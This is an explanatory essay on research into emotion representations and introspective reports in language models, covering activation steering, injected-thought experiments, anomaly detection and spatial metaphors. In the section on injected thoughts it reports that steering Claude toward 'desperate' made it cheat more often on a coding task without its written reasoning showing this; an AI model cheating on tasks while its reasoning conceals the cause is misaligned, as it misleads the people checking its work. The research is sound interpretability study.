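A lasting mood could exist in a form these methods don't detect. Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. It identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of held-out cases, depending on the situation, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that any persistent state might be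 non-linear or might lie in information that attention heads retrieve when needed.

Sofroniew and colleagues call behaviour that such vectors influence "functional emotions", and stress that this doesn't imply felt experience. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) is similarly cautious and says the evidence concerns emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions.

### Why a valence axis is not up and down

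A valence axis gives every emotion one number. Joy scores higher than gloom, but "higher" here only describes the numbers. PCA doesn't fix which end of an axis is positive, so multiplying every score by −1 would put joy at the bottom of the chart without changing the distances between emotions.

Up/down is a relation between two things in space, and containment also involves a boundary. Two numbers for each emotion can't represent either relation. The order of emotions along an axis is transitive, like the order of prices or ages, so transitivity isn't evidence of a spatial schema.

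HAPPY IS UP would be more than a phrase in a model only if the model used some of its structure for height to represent a good mood. Researchers could test this by adding the difference between the activations for "happy" and "sad" while the model reads a story about a lamp and a table, then asking which is higher. They could also shift the activations from "below" to "above" in a story about someone's day and ask how she feels. Phrases such as "in high spirits" could produce either effect, and the test would again need an unrelated scale as a control. A model might also link height and mood only when it chooses words, without using height to work out anything about moods.

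Metaphors of containment involve more structure. Someone who bottles up her anger has it inside her, under pressure, behind a barrier that may give way. Sofroniew and colleagues found a separate representation for a related situation, in which a character stays outwardly calm although the circumstances would normally make him angry. An English speaker would say that he keeps his anger in, but a model can distinguish the emotion someone expresses from the one his circumstances call for without representing an inside or a boundary. To show that the model represents containment, one would need evidence that the vector supports conclusions about containers, for example that adding more anger makes an outburst more likely and letting a little out makes it less likely. Even then, the model could have learned those conclusions from writing about anger, where they are common.

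### Reports of injected thoughts

When Sofroniew and colleagues used an emotion vector to steer Claude towards "desperate" in the coding task, it cheated more often, but its written reasoning showed no obvious desperation. Whether a model has such a state is a separate question from whether it can report it.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

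1. Accuracy. The description has to be true of the state.
2. Grounding. The state has to cause the description, so that a different state would have led to a different one. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may just be repeating what it learned in training.
3. Internality. The influence has to run inside the network and not through text that the model has already written. A model that keeps mentioning dust and then concludes that it must be thinking about dust fails here.
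4. Metacognitive representation. The model has to register that it is in the state before it puts this into words. If a vector for "love" merely makes the word "love" more likely after "I am thinking about", the model has recognised nothing.

To test these, Lindsey injected known concepts, a form of steering. For example, he recorded Claude's activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, added the dust vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly.

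Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Some versions Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms. Models trained only to predict text also gave many, and none of them succeeded more often than false alarms alone would explain. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best.

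Several controls exclude simple explanations. The vectors didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model also wasn't saying yes just because that let it talk about dust, since it still detected 18% of injections when the prompt let it discuss any concept after saying no. Random vectors were less effective, even when they were much longer. In a separate experiment, Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" as Claude's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model called the word an accident, but accepted it as intended if he had also injected "bread" into its earlier activations.

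The evidence is reasonably good for the first three criteria. For the fourth, Lindsey offers only the indirect argument that answering "yes" requires a step beyond saying the injected word.

### Spatial words in the reports

Many of the replies use spatial language. After an injection of "poetry", Claude described "something arriving from outside my usual generative process". In a version of the test that didn't mention injection, it described "architectural spaces layered within my processing" after an injection of "amphitheaters".

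Lindsey warns that only the detection and the name of the concept can be checked, and that the model may have made up the rest. The spatial details are particularly doubtful. The architecture probably comes from the injected concept, since an amphitheatre is a building. The "outside" in the poetry reply may come from the question, because talk of injecting a thought into a mind is already a containment metaphor. In another reply, the model used the same metaphor when it denied sensing an outside idea "intruding into my thinking". If the words appear whether or not the model reports an injection, they can't be a description of one.

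The phrase "from outside" is still accurate in a sense, because the vector came from outside the model's normal processing. It is grounded if the model would have produced a different phrase had the unusual state come from the prompt.

### A detector for anything odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true in the same trials, so a model could pass with a general anomaly detector. To test this, they added a third condition, called "gaslight", in which nobody changes the activations but the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and relates everything to it.

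When the only options were an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Claude's pattern, detecting many injections with very few false alarms in ordinary trials. They also labelled gaslight trials, in which the prompt was manipulated, as injections. This doesn't show that they couldn't tell the two apart, because they had no option for a manipulated prompt and "injected" was arguably the closer answer. The version with three options gives stronger evidence. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced the original pattern and also failed with three options.

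These models can't reliably distinguish an injected vector from an instruction, so a report from them that "a thought came from outside" would not be grounded. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude, so the result may not apply to it.

A model could name the injected concept correctly without representing the fact that it is thinking about that concept. An anomaly detector could produce the "yes", and the injected vector could then make "dust" the most likely next word. Together, these two mechanisms would meet all the requirements for a success in Lindsey's test.

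To count a report as introspection, Singh and colleagues want evidence that it depends on the model's internal states and that one of the model's representations is about another. They point out that an ordinary computer program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective one can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large would be reliable and causally connected to the change, but it wouldn't monitor anything. Singh and colleagues claim that detection alone doesn't establish introspection, but they don't conclude that models can't introspect.

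They found a more basic problem in another type of experiment, where models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. In one study, the labels reflected whether a model's own knowledge or a false statement in the prompt had more influence. Simple probes given only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted these labels about as well as the models did, or better. In another study, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label once the labels no longer reflected anything in the text. A report can look like self-knowledge when the prompt alone is enough to produce it, and this could easily be true of a reply full of metaphors for the mind.

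### Naming the place of a change

Zou, Sun and colleagues offer a partial answer in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026). They gave models a prompt with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The text was the same in every case, so it contained no clue. Only the first token of the answer counted, so the model couldn't learn anything from its own output.

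The table averages results over three types of label (digits, letters and number words). When the labels are shuffled, the third word might be labeled 7. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Right position, labels in order | Right position, labels shuffled | Correct "none", labels in order | Correct "none", labels shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 59% | 50% | 93% | 86% |
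| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 31% | 87% | 39% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 53% | 97% | 79% |

These scores are far above chance, but Zou and colleagues had selected the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the scores don't describe concepts in general. With shuffled labels, Llama also reported a change in most trials without one, so its reports were not very reliable.

Two groups of attention heads are mainly responsible for these reports. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influences whether the model reports any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which one. When the researchers patched in gate heads from an injection at one word and router heads from an injection at another, the models named the router's word in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's word in 3% to 5%. Resetting the gate heads to their normal state suppressed reports even when the router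 heads still carried the location.

The results rule out the simplest detector that Singh and colleagues describe, which responds to the size of a change. With random vectors of the same length, the models did worse than chance at finding the position. Concepts that the models located well didn't produce much larger changes than the others, but their changes lined up better with what the gate heads read. Putting the concept's word into the text had little effect, so the models weren't just detecting an odd word.

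It doesn't exclude a more selective detector. The gate heads could respond to meaningful content that doesn't belong at a position, without representing that the content is in the model's own activations. Zou and colleagues would count this as introspection, because they consider detecting an internal change introspective if it satisfies Lindsey's criteria, and anomaly detection is one way to do so. They regard the two-stage circuit as evidence that the answer isn't a direct translation of the injected vector, which seems right, since the vector for "dust" has no particular connection with the label 6. Singh and colleagues would still require a distinct process that represents the first one. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how strictly to define "introspection".

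### Whether the words follow the state

For the question about metaphor, the important difference is between a spatial word that comes with the content of a state and one that follows its form. Researchers could separate the two by injecting states whose shape they have chosen. Suppose they inject "joy" or "grief" over ten words, with a strength that either grows or fades from the first word to the last, and then ask whether the state was rising or sinking. The two explanations make different predictions:

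| Injected state | If the words follow the content | If the words follow the shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joy, growing | rising | rising |
| Joy, fading | rising | sinking |
| Grief, growing | sinking | rising |
| Grief, fading | sinking | sinking |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the explanations. A model that calls growing grief "sinking" is probably using the English convention that sadness is down, but if it says "rising", something about the state has affected the word. This is complicated a little by the fact that people also speak of deepening grief. Neutral concepts such as "dust" and "bread" would avoid the conflict, and the experimenters would have to omit phrases like "in your mind" from the question. The experiment should also include a gaslight condition, in which the prompt describes a rising or sinking mood but nothing is injected.

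Neither Lindsey nor Singh and colleagues ran a test of this kind. Zou and colleagues came closest, because they knew where in a row of words each change was, and the models' answers varied with that location. When they redirected the router heads' attention to a different word, the models most often named that word instead. The answers therefore depended on a location within the model's own activations. But the prompt supplied the labels and asked for one of them, so the experiment can't show whether a model would choose matching spatial words on its own.

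A negative result would be hard to interpret, because a model may use a representation without being able to describe it. Zou and colleagues cite a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*, as a study of which representations a model can put into words. The "global workspace" in the title is an idea from consciousness research, where it means a limited set of contents available to many processes at once. If only representations of that kind can appear in reports, a model might use a curve such as the one for line length well and still be unable to describe its shape accurately.

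The experiment with ten words could also include a boundary. An experimenter would put brackets around the third to sixth words, inject a concept at the fifth, and ask the model whether the change was inside or outside the brackets. Moving the brackets to the sixth to ninth words, with the injection still at the fifth, would switch the correct answer from inside to outside. The model could not find the answer from the text alone, which contains no sign of the injection, or from the injection's position alone, which is the same both times. Having read many phrases like "in my mind" wouldn't help it either.
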